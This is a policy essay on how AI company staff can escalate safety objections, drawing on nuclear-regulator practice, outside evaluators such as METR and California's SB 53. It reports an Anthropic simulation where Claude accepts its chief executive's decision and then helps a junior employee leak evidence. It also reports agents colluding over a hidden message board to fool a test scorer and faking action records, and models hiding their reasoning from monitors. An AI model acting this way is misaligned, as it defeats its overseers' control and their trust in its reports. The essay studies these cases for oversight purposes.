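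Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, reviewed both NRC processes for the agency and found wide agreement among staff and managers that it should keep them even if they never changed a decision, because staff should have a formal hearing. He also found that people who file objections worry mainly about whether the process works, while those who rule on them worry mainly about the time it takes. Both concerns are likely at an AI company, where the people ruling on objections will also be trying to launch a product.

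Even a successful objection may achieve little. In April 2018 an NRC panel supported an employee who had criticised the agency's sanctions against the owner of the Cooper nuclear plant in Nebraska. Almost four months later, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice* (2018) reported no sign that the regional office had corrected the errors or explained itself. The group is a critic of the agency, and the office may have corrected the errors without making it public.

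### What does not carry over to an AI developer

The biggest difference between an AI company and the NRC or NASA is how independent the reviewers are. The NRC does not sell reactors, and NASA's technical authorities do not depend on a project for their funding. At an AI company, every internal reviewer ultimately works for a chief executive who wants to launch products. Only the board does not report to the chief executive, so the escalation path has to end there.

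Proceeding at risk is also more dangerous with an AI model than with a NASA project, where a team can keep building during a dispute and still stop before the flight. An AI company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot undo harm the model has already caused or recall a model that people have downloaded. Preparations can therefore continue during a dispute, but the release should usually wait.

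Objections at a public agency can become public. An employee of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can ask it to publish the file on an objection, and anyone can request the agency's records under freedom of information law. A private company can keep an objection secret indefinitely, so the board may be the only reader with any independence from the decision.

### A five-step path

This path is a proposal for an employee whose finding has not received a satisfactory answer.

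| Who decides | What the employee submits | Answer due | What the company records | The release meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague or manager | The six-part evidence note | 1 working day | The manager's written answer | Preparations continue |
| Safety lead | The note, the manager's answer and a short reply to it | 2 working days | A joint statement of agreed facts and the point in dispute | The lead can start a ten-day hold |
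| Safety advisory group | The joint statement and any new test results | 3 working days | The group's answer and any dissent within it, in the release reports | The group can start the hold, and makes no release recommendation before it answers |
| Chief executive | The complete file | 2 working days | A signed decision with reasons | No release before the signature |
| Board safety committee | The file and the chief executive's reasons | 2 working days | The committee's decision, in its minutes | After the hold ends, the chief executive may release the model but must first notify the committee, which can order a delay |

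The five deadlines add up to ten working days, the same length as the temporary hold proposed in the previous section. A missed deadline counts as a refusal, so the employee can take the concern to the next level the next day. An employee can skip the manager if the manager is responsible for the launch date.

The joint statement and the notice to a higher level come from NASA's rules. The rule that everyone signing off sees the objection comes from the NRC's non-concurrence process. Both include written reasons, and Harrison reports that the US Food and Drug Administration requires a memo from any decision-maker who rejects a reviewer's recommendation. The deadlines are new, and nobody has tested them on a model launch. OpenAI's board committee could already take the last step.

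An employee cannot start the hold, which limits any one person's ability to stall a launch. Without a hold, an objection that reaches the advisory group on the eve of a launch would delay it by at most five working days, and the group and the chief executive could answer a weak objection within an hour. A company could also decline to reopen an issue it has already dealt with unless there is significant new information, as the NRC does.

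Employees will need help using the path. NASA, the Food and Drug Administration and Pfizer all had an ombudsman, a neutral person who helps settle disputes, when Harrison compared their programmes. Harrison recommended that the NRC use similar skills. If people are unwilling to put their name to an objection, the NRC allows a manager to submit it for them. California requires large AI developers to provide an anonymous channel (covered in a later section).

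### The invented finding on the path

Suppose the launch is planned for working day 12, counting from the day the engineer writes to a manager.

- **Day 1:** The engineer sends the six-part note and asks for 5,000 fresh runs. The manager replies on day 2 that three failures prove nothing and the date is fixed.
- **Day 4:** The engineer and the safety lead agree on the facts but not on whether they matter. The lead starts the hold and asks another team to run the test.
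- **Day 9:** The team finds 30 failures in 5,000 runs. The rate is 0.6%, above the 0.4% that the engineer had named in advance as the limit.
- **Day 12:** The advisory group recommends waiting until the company has tested a filter that stops the model from switching off alerts. One member disagrees, and the release reports include both views.
- **Day 14:** The chief executive decides to release the model without the filter and to look for failures afterwards in the logs. The written reasons go to the board's committee, and the hold ends.
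- **Day 16:** The committee delays the launch until the test of the filter is complete.

If the chief executive had released the model on day 14, while the committee was still reading the file, the release could have affected users. At 200,000 coding tasks a day, the model would probably have switched off between 1,600 and 3,400 alerts in those two days. The committee should therefore be able to order a short delay as soon as it receives the notice.

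If the committee had agreed with the chief executive, the launch would have gone ahead four days late with the objection on file. The engineer would have had to do any work the launch involved, as the NRC expects of its staff after a final decision. If the repeat had found only 5 failures in 5,000, the engineer should have withdrawn the objection, and the safety lead could have lifted the hold on day 9, leaving the launch on schedule.

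### What happens to people who object

People who have used the NRC's processes often think doing so hurt them. In a 2013 survey of staff who had filed non-concurrences, 75% reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work activities, and only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views. A spokesman responded that a division chief who had objected to a staff paper that January still had his management job, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014).

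The survey measured perceptions in a small group. The agency's enforcement office warned against generalising from such surveys in a later study, included in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). But the study also describes a 2010 audit in which the inspector general confirmed that several people had received lower ratings right after filing, but could not show that filing was the cause.

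Surveys of the whole agency are more encouraging. The share of employees who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015. But in 2015 about 15% would not have used the formal processes, and 82% of those, or roughly one in eight of all employees, feared negative consequences.

A rule against retaliation settles little when the company gives a different reason for dismissing someone. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a planned "adult mode" and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The public evidence does not establish which account is true. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), who are campaigning for stronger legal protection, argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower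 Protection Right On Its First Try* that retaliation is almost impossible to prove in such a case, and that this discourages everyone still at the company. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026, covered in the next section, led to a similar dispute.

An independent check would help both the employee and the company. For a year after someone escalates a concern, a board member with no stake in the launch could review any proposal to dismiss them, demote them or lower their rating, giving more weight to evidence from before the objection. If the person had committed misconduct, the company would have an independent finding to support its decision.

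Employees who do not trust internal channels may take their concerns elsewhere. The NRC's study lists Congress, interest groups and the media as likely destinations. In November 2026 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic thought some unreleased models were too dangerous to release (summarised in IBTimes UK, 2026). According to the story, some models had concealed how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Some insiders wanted new training to stop, and employees feared that leaders would put profit before safety.

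OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that a model can still be dangerous when only staff use it, and that it may delay its work or withhold models even at its own expense.

It is unclear how many employees share these doubts or whether the sources had first objected inside their companies. If they had not, this is a large-scale case of what NASA's engineers call churn. The NRC lets several employees sign one objection if they have the same reasons. At an AI developer, a joint objection would give the advisory group specific claims to check, and the board would know how many people supported them.

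### When an AI system raises the concern

AI models now help with safety research, so they may find problems before any employee does. In July 2026 Anthropic published research that included a simulation of this situation. According to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *This is AI out of control* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5, under the name Atlas, assisted a fictional Anthropic safety team and had access to staff messages, calendars and research files. Its instructions included being honest and doing "the right thing, even when it's hard". The scenario led it to conflicting results in a safety evaluation of a forthcoming Claude model.

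Claude raised the problem with the team and then emailed a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to check that he had seen all the evidence. He replied that he had reviewed it and decided to proceed. Claude said it respected his decision, but then tried to alert outside researchers. When that failed, it gave the evidence to a junior employee called Jenny and encouraged and helped her to leak it.

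Anthropic called the simulated incidents in the study "clear misaligned behaviour". The lead researcher, Aengus Lynch, said the behaviour was an example of AI out of control even if the motives were ethical, and asked who would be accountable for a leak that the model had encouraged. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, doubted that the scenario predicts behaviour in real workplaces, because researchers can design a scenario to produce a particular outcome. He also thought Anthropic had an incentive to present AI models as dangerous.

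Shenk's objection limits what the simulation can show, but the simulation does show that a model can accept a refusal in writing and then work around it, so a company cannot rely on the model's assurance that the matter is closed. The simulation does not establish how often a model would do this, and the researchers tested an older model with instructions that encouraged moral independence.

Claude's first steps were good. It found conflicting evidence, told the team and made sure the decision-maker had seen it. A company would lose useful warnings if it trained models never to raise such concerns. Anthropic has already given Mythos 5 an approved way to raise them, by asking it whether a draft system card left out anything important.

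One workable rule would let a model send a finding and its supporting records to the safety lead but take no further action. The safety lead would give the finding to a named employee, who would check it and decide whether to take it further. That employee would be accountable for each later step and would state in the note that the finding came from a model. The company would log the model's messages and block it from contacting outsiders about the matter. The employee would keep every right to escalate, including to the board. In the simulation, Claude bypassed the board, going from the chief executive to outsiders.

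Decision-makers should also check a model's findings as strictly as an employee's. A model might misread the evidence, or it might have something like a stake in the result if it is assessing a model that may replace it.

### Signs that the path is failing

Verbal answers are an early warning that the escalation process may be failing. The NRC requires no written record of informal discussions, which makes them easier to have but leaves no record to check later. In the proposed path, even the manager's one-line refusal has to be in writing. A company can count how many escalations have a written answer at every step, and how many of those answers came before the release.

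Objections may also be missing from the release file. To check for this, someone outside the launch team can compare the safety lead's list of escalations with the reports that the chief executive signed. Resolved objections belong in the file too. Under the NRC's rules, if an objector later approves a document, the official copy doesn't show that anyone objected, although the agency keeps the objection form. At a company, the same rule would make it hard to see whether someone changed their mind because of evidence or pressure.

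The content of the answers also matters, because a reply that mentions only the launch date, like the one the two OpenAI employees reportedly received, does not address the risk.

Another bad sign is that people get results only through personal contacts, because employees without them may be left waiting. According to DT Next, the security researcher Patrick Wardle reported a flaw in ChatGPT through OpenAI's official programme in September 2026, and the report stalled until he contacted friends at the company and its security chief directly.

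A fall in objections, like a fall in disclosures, can be a good or a bad sign. Anonymous staff surveys can help show which. If many employees say they doubt that a model is safe but the release file contains no objections, the company should find out why before it launches the model.

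## Working with outside evaluators

Arguments over an employee's finding are often about whether it is real. An outside evaluator, an independent organisation that a developer lets examine its models or practices, can help settle the question because it has no launch date to meet. In the invented example, the manager who told the engineer that three failures in 500 tasks prove nothing would have found it harder to say that to an outside evaluator such as METR.

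An outside evaluator can't stop a release. It can only inform the decision-makers and, if its terms allow, the public later.

### From an employee's note to an outside result

No developer has published a procedure for handing an employee's finding to an outside evaluator. The steps below are a proposal based partly on what developers already do.

1. The employee gives the six-part evidence note to the safety lead, or to a colleague whom the company has named as its contact with the evaluator.
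2. The contact passes on the note and gives the evaluator access to the same snapshot of the model. OpenAI and Anthropic already let METR test some models before release.
3. The evaluator repeats the test or checks the records, then writes down the result and anything it could not see.
4. The result goes into the release reports before the advisers make their recommendation. OpenAI's advisory group can already ask for outside experts, and outside reviewers sometimes assess Anthropic's risk reports.

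Evaluators may also approach employees themselves. METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report drew on non-public evidence that included internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. An employee with a finding that nobody had requested could mention it in such an interview. In October 2026 METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Privacy would matter most to employees whose managers have already turned them down.

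An Anthropic employee started a collaboration in which a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of the company's internal monitoring and security systems. The researcher found several new weaknesses, and METR used the results in its risk assessment of four developers. This is the closest recorded case of an employee's initiative reaching a risk assessment through an outsider. Nothing suggests that the employee acted without permission, so it is a precedent for staff initiative but not for covert work.

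Outside reviews can come too late to affect a release decision. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work, shows that it published reviews of two chapters of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November. Anthropic may have heard METR's views earlier, but a review that appears two months after the report can only influence later releases.

### Four forms of access

Outside evaluators most commonly test models under a non-disclosure agreement. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model, a version without the usual restrictions, the model's raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, some of which involved the model trying to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. An employee's finding could reach evaluators in the same way, but only if the staff who assemble the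 material include it. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the text for confidential material and leave the conclusions alone. METR still warned the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

In February and March 2026, METR assessed risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The companies saw the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them very robust.

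This exercise examined companies and did not depend on any product launch, so it would suit a finding about a model that only staff will ever use. It would be badly timed for a finding about next week's launch.

Other evaluators work on the company's premises for a limited period, as in the three-week exercise at Anthropic. In October 2026 METR published the results of another such exercise, at OpenAI. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

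The deepest access so far is the "employee-like" arrangement that Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The arrangement excludes customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture (a model's internal design).

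Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories that it set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. Other evaluators have less freedom, such as SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that does narrowly defined reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic has also defined a middle level, whose evaluators would see more than SecureBio does and could publish without approval.

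The Anthropic arrangement changes the most for covert safety work, because an employee there can tell a METR evaluator about an odd test result in ordinary conversation, without first persuading anyone to commission an outside review.

### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and the result shows what evaluators can learn in a few days and how much depends on the terms they work under. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the inquiry in unusual detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work on OpenAI's premises with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whom METR had hired as a contractor. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to hide what they were doing.

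The plan allowed METR two days. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, records of what individual agents did and wrote, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out the gaps in the data in its draft reports. OpenAI invited the team back twice and eventually supplied about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, as well as a copy of the message board that the agents had secretly used. The team worked there for six days in total and spoke in some depth with nine researchers.

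It found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, and less to steal answers. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of actions, all of them small trials.

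METR's team could not query the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The team also could not read the transcripts properly, because each person would have had to get through about 72 a day, and many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. It therefore relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, though copies of that model made up about 5% of the attackers. In one case the analysing agent failed to spell out that an attacker's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed.

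OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the broad scope and terms of the inquiry. METR's private report had quoted more than 100 snippets of the models' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public report to 30, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some context about how it had trained and used the main model. METR stated that, apart from the removals marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

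Critics replied that no one should call such an inquiry independent. OpenAI could edit the result and could also refuse access the next time, which gives an evaluator a reason to be gentle even when the company asks for no changes. METR largely conceded the point about access, acknowledging that it depends on good relations with companies and had worried that a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. These concerns affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but it stood by its substantive conclusions. METR also changed emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, whereas in the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation it had reported making no changes of tone as a result of the company's review.

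The limited scope probably mattered more than the redactions, which left in the number of agents that joined the attack, a fact about as embarrassing as any in the case. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern and how it had arisen in training. It also excluded the months before 26 June and everything after 13 July, although OpenAI had itself disclosed that agents used unauthorised message boards from May and compromised its infrastructure after 13 July. Someone deciding whether to release the next model would have wanted answers to those questions.

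### Independence by invitation

Anthropic's standard is that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment for these assessments but accepts free use of models. It used roughly $400,000 worth in the Hugging Face inquiry, less than 1% of the about $71 million in funding commitments it raised in the six months to August 2026. Companies therefore have little financial influence over METR, but they have strong influence through their control of its access.

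Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also thought METR would fail the independence rules for accountants, and quoted METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The essay appeared a month before Anthropic announced its terms. METR's right to publish answers part of the criticism, but Anthropic still chose its evaluator.

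Companies have a fair argument for limiting outside access, because every person with access is another possible source of leaks. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents of its own. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information.

Weak independence does less damage to an informal finding than to a general judgement about a company's safety. A second evaluator could check whether a snapshot switches off alerts in more than 0.4% of tasks, but judging whether a company is careful enough leaves much more room for a favourable interpretation.

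### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The dispute is largely about how employees may talk to outside safety organisations, and much of the evidence is still private. The Wall Street Journal has published the fullest account.

Korbak, Balesni and Wang wanted people to remain able to read how AI models reason. Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper arguing for this before they joined OpenAI, and Wang was a co-author. In the summer of 2026, staff at AI companies were discussing more opaque designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer of the steps. Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid this change. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose members included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's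 chief scientist.

By August, Balesni and colleagues had written a similar proposal, under which companies would agree not to pursue designs that prevent people from seeing a model's written reasoning. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it. He says he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets. If that is right, the proposal went through approved channels and reached more senior people than most employees' ideas do.

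Korbak also dealt with Greenblatt as OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry, on which Greenblatt was working. People inside OpenAI disagreed about the inquiry's scope. Korbak complained that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that the company had not approved.

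On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI was investigating the leak. Its security staff called in several people, including the three researchers, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked for the Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear. A week later the company called all three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

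The two sides have since given the following accounts to the Journal, on X, and in an NPR story that KJZZ published as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

| Matter | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account | What nobody has made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive information | The three broke clear policies more than once, and not only in work with the outside evaluator | None of them ever shared confidential information with outsiders | What the information was and who received it |
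| Contact with outsiders | The dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns | Company representatives told Korbak that the reason was how he communicated with METR, and Balesni that he spoke too much to safety organisations | The exact limits of what OpenAI had authorised |
| Signal | The company had not approved it, but its use was not the only reason | Leaders cited disappearing messages as a reason; Korbak calls them basic security practice | What the messages contained |
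| An executive's email | The company had no problem with the access itself | The company told Wang that repeated access was the reason; she had asked it to remove the access almost a year earlier, and reported opening one sensitive message by mistake | What OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong |
| Reasons in writing | The company's public statements give no specifics | None of the three received a written explanation of what they had mishandled | The findings of the internal investigation |

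Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies giving confidential information to The Information. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

The email matter is the hardest to understand. If OpenAI did not object to the access, it must object to something else, perhaps how Wang handled what she read, but it has not said what. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi Mowshowitz grants that a company can have legal, ethical and practical reasons for not explaining a dismissal to the public. Those reasons are much weaker grounds for not giving the dismissed people a written explanation.

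On 8 October, the three safety researchers OpenAI had fired published a letter to its Safety and Security Committee, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). They urged the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor frontier models, and support open discussion between its own safety researchers and others. They also asked for clear rules on working with outside organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the letter defended Balesni, who it said had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything.

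A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but it has not. The joint test of its monitoring came out two weeks after the letter. The effect on staff is harder to judge. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns, which is plausible but comes from one side of the dispute.

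### Rules of contact

A careful employee could not have worked out from the public record what OpenAI allows. Korbak had permission to talk to METR and, by his account, lost his job over how he did it. The table compares the rules proposed below with Anthropic's terms for METR and with what OpenAI and METR have disclosed about the Hugging Face inquiry.

| Rule | Proposal | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and METR |
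|---|---|---|---|
| Named contacts | A list of the evaluator's staff, the company's contacts and the subjects they may discuss | Six METR staff, with whom employees may talk much as they do with colleagues | A collaboration team that included Korbak; nine researchers answered questions |
| Approved tools | A company-run channel that keeps every message | Company hardware and internal tools | Internal Slack, but not Signal |
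| Never shared | A short fixed list, with a safety summary in place of each withheld item | Customer data, privileged information, model architecture | OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published text |
| Access requests | A written answer in two working days, with reasons for a refusal | Standing access, so METR has less to ask for | More data on two return visits, after METR noted gaps |
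| Contesting a refusal | The evaluator may disclose the refusal; the employee may escalate it | METR may publicly dispute redactions | Both sides seek agreed wording, and METR states whether anything important is missing |

When staff get permission to talk with outsiders, naming the subjects matters as much as naming the people. In the same summer, Greenblatt was an outside advocate of readable reasoning, the author of a proposal that Balesni had circulated, and a contractor on METR's inquiry. Permission to discuss one of these subjects with him did not obviously cover the other two.

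The rule on tools has a drawback. Disappearing messages protect secrets if someone steals a phone, which is presumably why Korbak defends them. But they also destroy evidence that could clear an employee whom the company later accuses of leaking. A secure company channel would solve both problems, and an employee who receives a message elsewhere should copy it there within a working day. Using the wrong app should count as a lesser offence than leaking, and the company should say in writing which offence it is alleging.

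Excluding model architecture is the hardest part to get right. Anthropic excludes it because of the high risk of leaks, and a stolen design could help a competitor. But the danger that worried Balesni and Korbak lies in the architecture itself. Under Anthropic's terms, an employee with the same worry could tell METR that a planned model will be harder to monitor but could not explain why. A safety summary would fill some of this gap. For instance, the company might tell the evaluator what share of the model's reasoning people can still read and how that share has changed since the last model, without describing the design.

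If a manager refuses to let an employee share a finding with the evaluator, the employee should be able to appeal through the escalation path. The independent check on dismissals proposed with that path should also cover employees who have talked to an evaluator.

### The invented finding with an evaluator involved

In the invented example, the safety lead started a hold on day 4 and asked another team to run 5,000 fresh tasks. Under the proposed rules, the lead would also send the engineer's note to the evaluator's named contact that day, on the approved channel. The engineer would first replace any customer code in the 500 tasks and leave out details of the model's design. If the company refuses to give the evaluator the snapshot over security concerns, and says so in writing on day 6, the evaluator can still check the other team's records when the run finishes on day 9.

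The evaluator would need to read many of those records. The team found 30 failures and marked 4,970 runs as clean. If the evaluator read 300 of the clean runs and found no missed failures, the rule of three from the evidence section would still allow a miss rate of up to 1%, or about 50 missed failures, more than the team had found. If it read 3,000 and found none, the limit would fall to about 5 missed failures. To read that many runs, the evaluator would need an AI model, preferably one from another developer, given METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol.

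Suppose the evaluator finds 15 cases that the team's scoring missed, in which the model left the alert on but redirected it to a channel nobody reads. The total is now 45 in 5,000, or 0.9%, and the best estimate of daily failures rises from 1,200 to 1,800. If this finding reaches the advisory group by day 12, it strengthens the case for testing the filter before launch. It also shows that a filter that blocks only the command for switching off alerts would miss a third of the cases found.

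If the chief executive releases the model anyway, the evaluator's terms determine whether it can publish its result. Under Anthropic's terms for METR, the evaluator could publish without the company's approval. Under an agreement like the one for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company could block publication, so the board's committee might be the only other body to see the result. In both cases the result should be in the release file by day 12, because publication after the launch would come too late for the first users.

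The engineer might instead have sent the 500 records to a friend at METR on Signal before telling anyone at the company. Under the sorting procedure for hidden projects, the engineer would have to report this the same day and should hand over a copy of the conversation. If the messages had already disappeared, the engineer could not show that they contained nothing secret. The company might also treat the finding as a by-product of a leak and spend the days before the launch investigating the engineer instead of the model.

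## Legal protection for employees who report safety concerns

Probably no American whistleblower law protects an engineer who sends test records to a friend at METR. Whistleblowing means reporting danger or wrongdoing through a channel that the law or a company policy protects. The relevant American laws list who may receive a report, and outside evaluators such as METR are on none of the lists. Protection also depends on the employee's job, the subject of the report and how the employee got the information. The last of these is the most awkward for covert work.

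This is not legal advice. The AI-specific rules are new and largely untested in court, and anyone in the engineer's position should talk to an employment lawyer before sending anything outside the company.

### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

Until recently, contracts did more than statutes to keep staff at AI companies quiet. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose vested equity (shares they had already earned). Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. After the press coverage, OpenAI released former staff from the promise and said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

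In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism, support open discussion of risks, and let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also asked companies to promise not to punish people who go public after other routes fail. American law has since partly addressed the complaint about legality, but it still does not protect employees who go public or report to an independent organisation.

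### Who can report what under SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Few companies publish how much computing they use for training. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers in January 2026, so staff at other developers may have had to guess whether the law covered their employer.

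Any employee can report a violation of SB 53, such as a large developer ignoring its own published safety framework or making a materially false statement about how it follows that framework. Protection for these reports comes mostly from an older statute, section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, which the employment lawyer Smith (2026) describes as the state's principal whistleblower law. It covers almost every employer in the state and reports about violations of almost any law, and it also protects people who refuse to do something illegal.

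Under SB 53, only a "covered employee" has the right to report a danger that breaks no law. This means someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that causes a loss of property. LawAI points out that on a broad reading anyone who works on information security would qualify, while on a narrow one only the people assigned to catastrophic risk would. A court may have to decide which is right. Contractors fall outside both readings, although AI companies often use them for safety testing.

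The word "responsible" is a particular problem for covert work because someone who tests a model without being assigned to is, almost by definition, not responsible for that test. An engineer whose job includes safety evaluation can still argue that the test was part of that job, but an engineer who builds coding tools has a much weaker claim, however good the test was.

SB 53 requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice in the workplace or by sending each of them a written notice at least once a year, which they must acknowledge. If a company sends individual notices, the list of recipients shows how it interprets "covered employee", which may help to settle who is covered.

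### The catastrophic risk threshold

A covered employee also needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, resulting from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of the following:

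- giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something else without oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

LawAI objects that the threshold, read literally, excludes a risk of 49 deaths. Hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents might not qualify either, and neither would a huge cyberattack that a human had ordered. LawAI also expects the threshold to deter employees from reporting, since they can rarely calculate how much harm a new kind of failure might do.

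The Hugging Face break-in shows how high the threshold for protection is. It fits the description of an unsupervised cyberattack, but nothing published suggests that it injured anyone or caused close to $1 billion in damage. An employee who had predicted it exactly would have needed reason to fear far greater harm to be protected.

### Recipients and the anonymous channel

Under SB 53, a covered employee may take a concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority, anyone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. They can also call the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. The list does not include journalists or outside researchers, and LawAI notes that the law does not explicitly protect employees who tell the public, even when danger is imminent. LawAI also doubts that "federal authority", which the law does not define,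 includes members of Congress.

Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also run an anonymous reporting channel for covered employees. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the company gives the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it shares the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

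The anonymous channel is the only part of the internal route to the board that California law requires. It prevents managers from suppressing a report, but it is slow. In the invented example, the company plans to launch on working day 12. If the engineer had used the channel on day 1, the first monthly update would have arrived around day 21, and the directors might not have seen the report for three months. The engineer should therefore use the channel alongside the faster escalation path, mainly to leave a record.

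The anonymous reporting channel leaves employees with two risks. SB 53 does not forbid a company from trying to identify who wrote a report, and LawAI thinks many companies could do so, especially if only covered employees have access to the channel. An employee also needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs "reasonable cause" to win a retaliation claim. Someone who reports an honest hunch could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and punishes them.

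### What an employee can win

SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove than usual. The employee must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal or other punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

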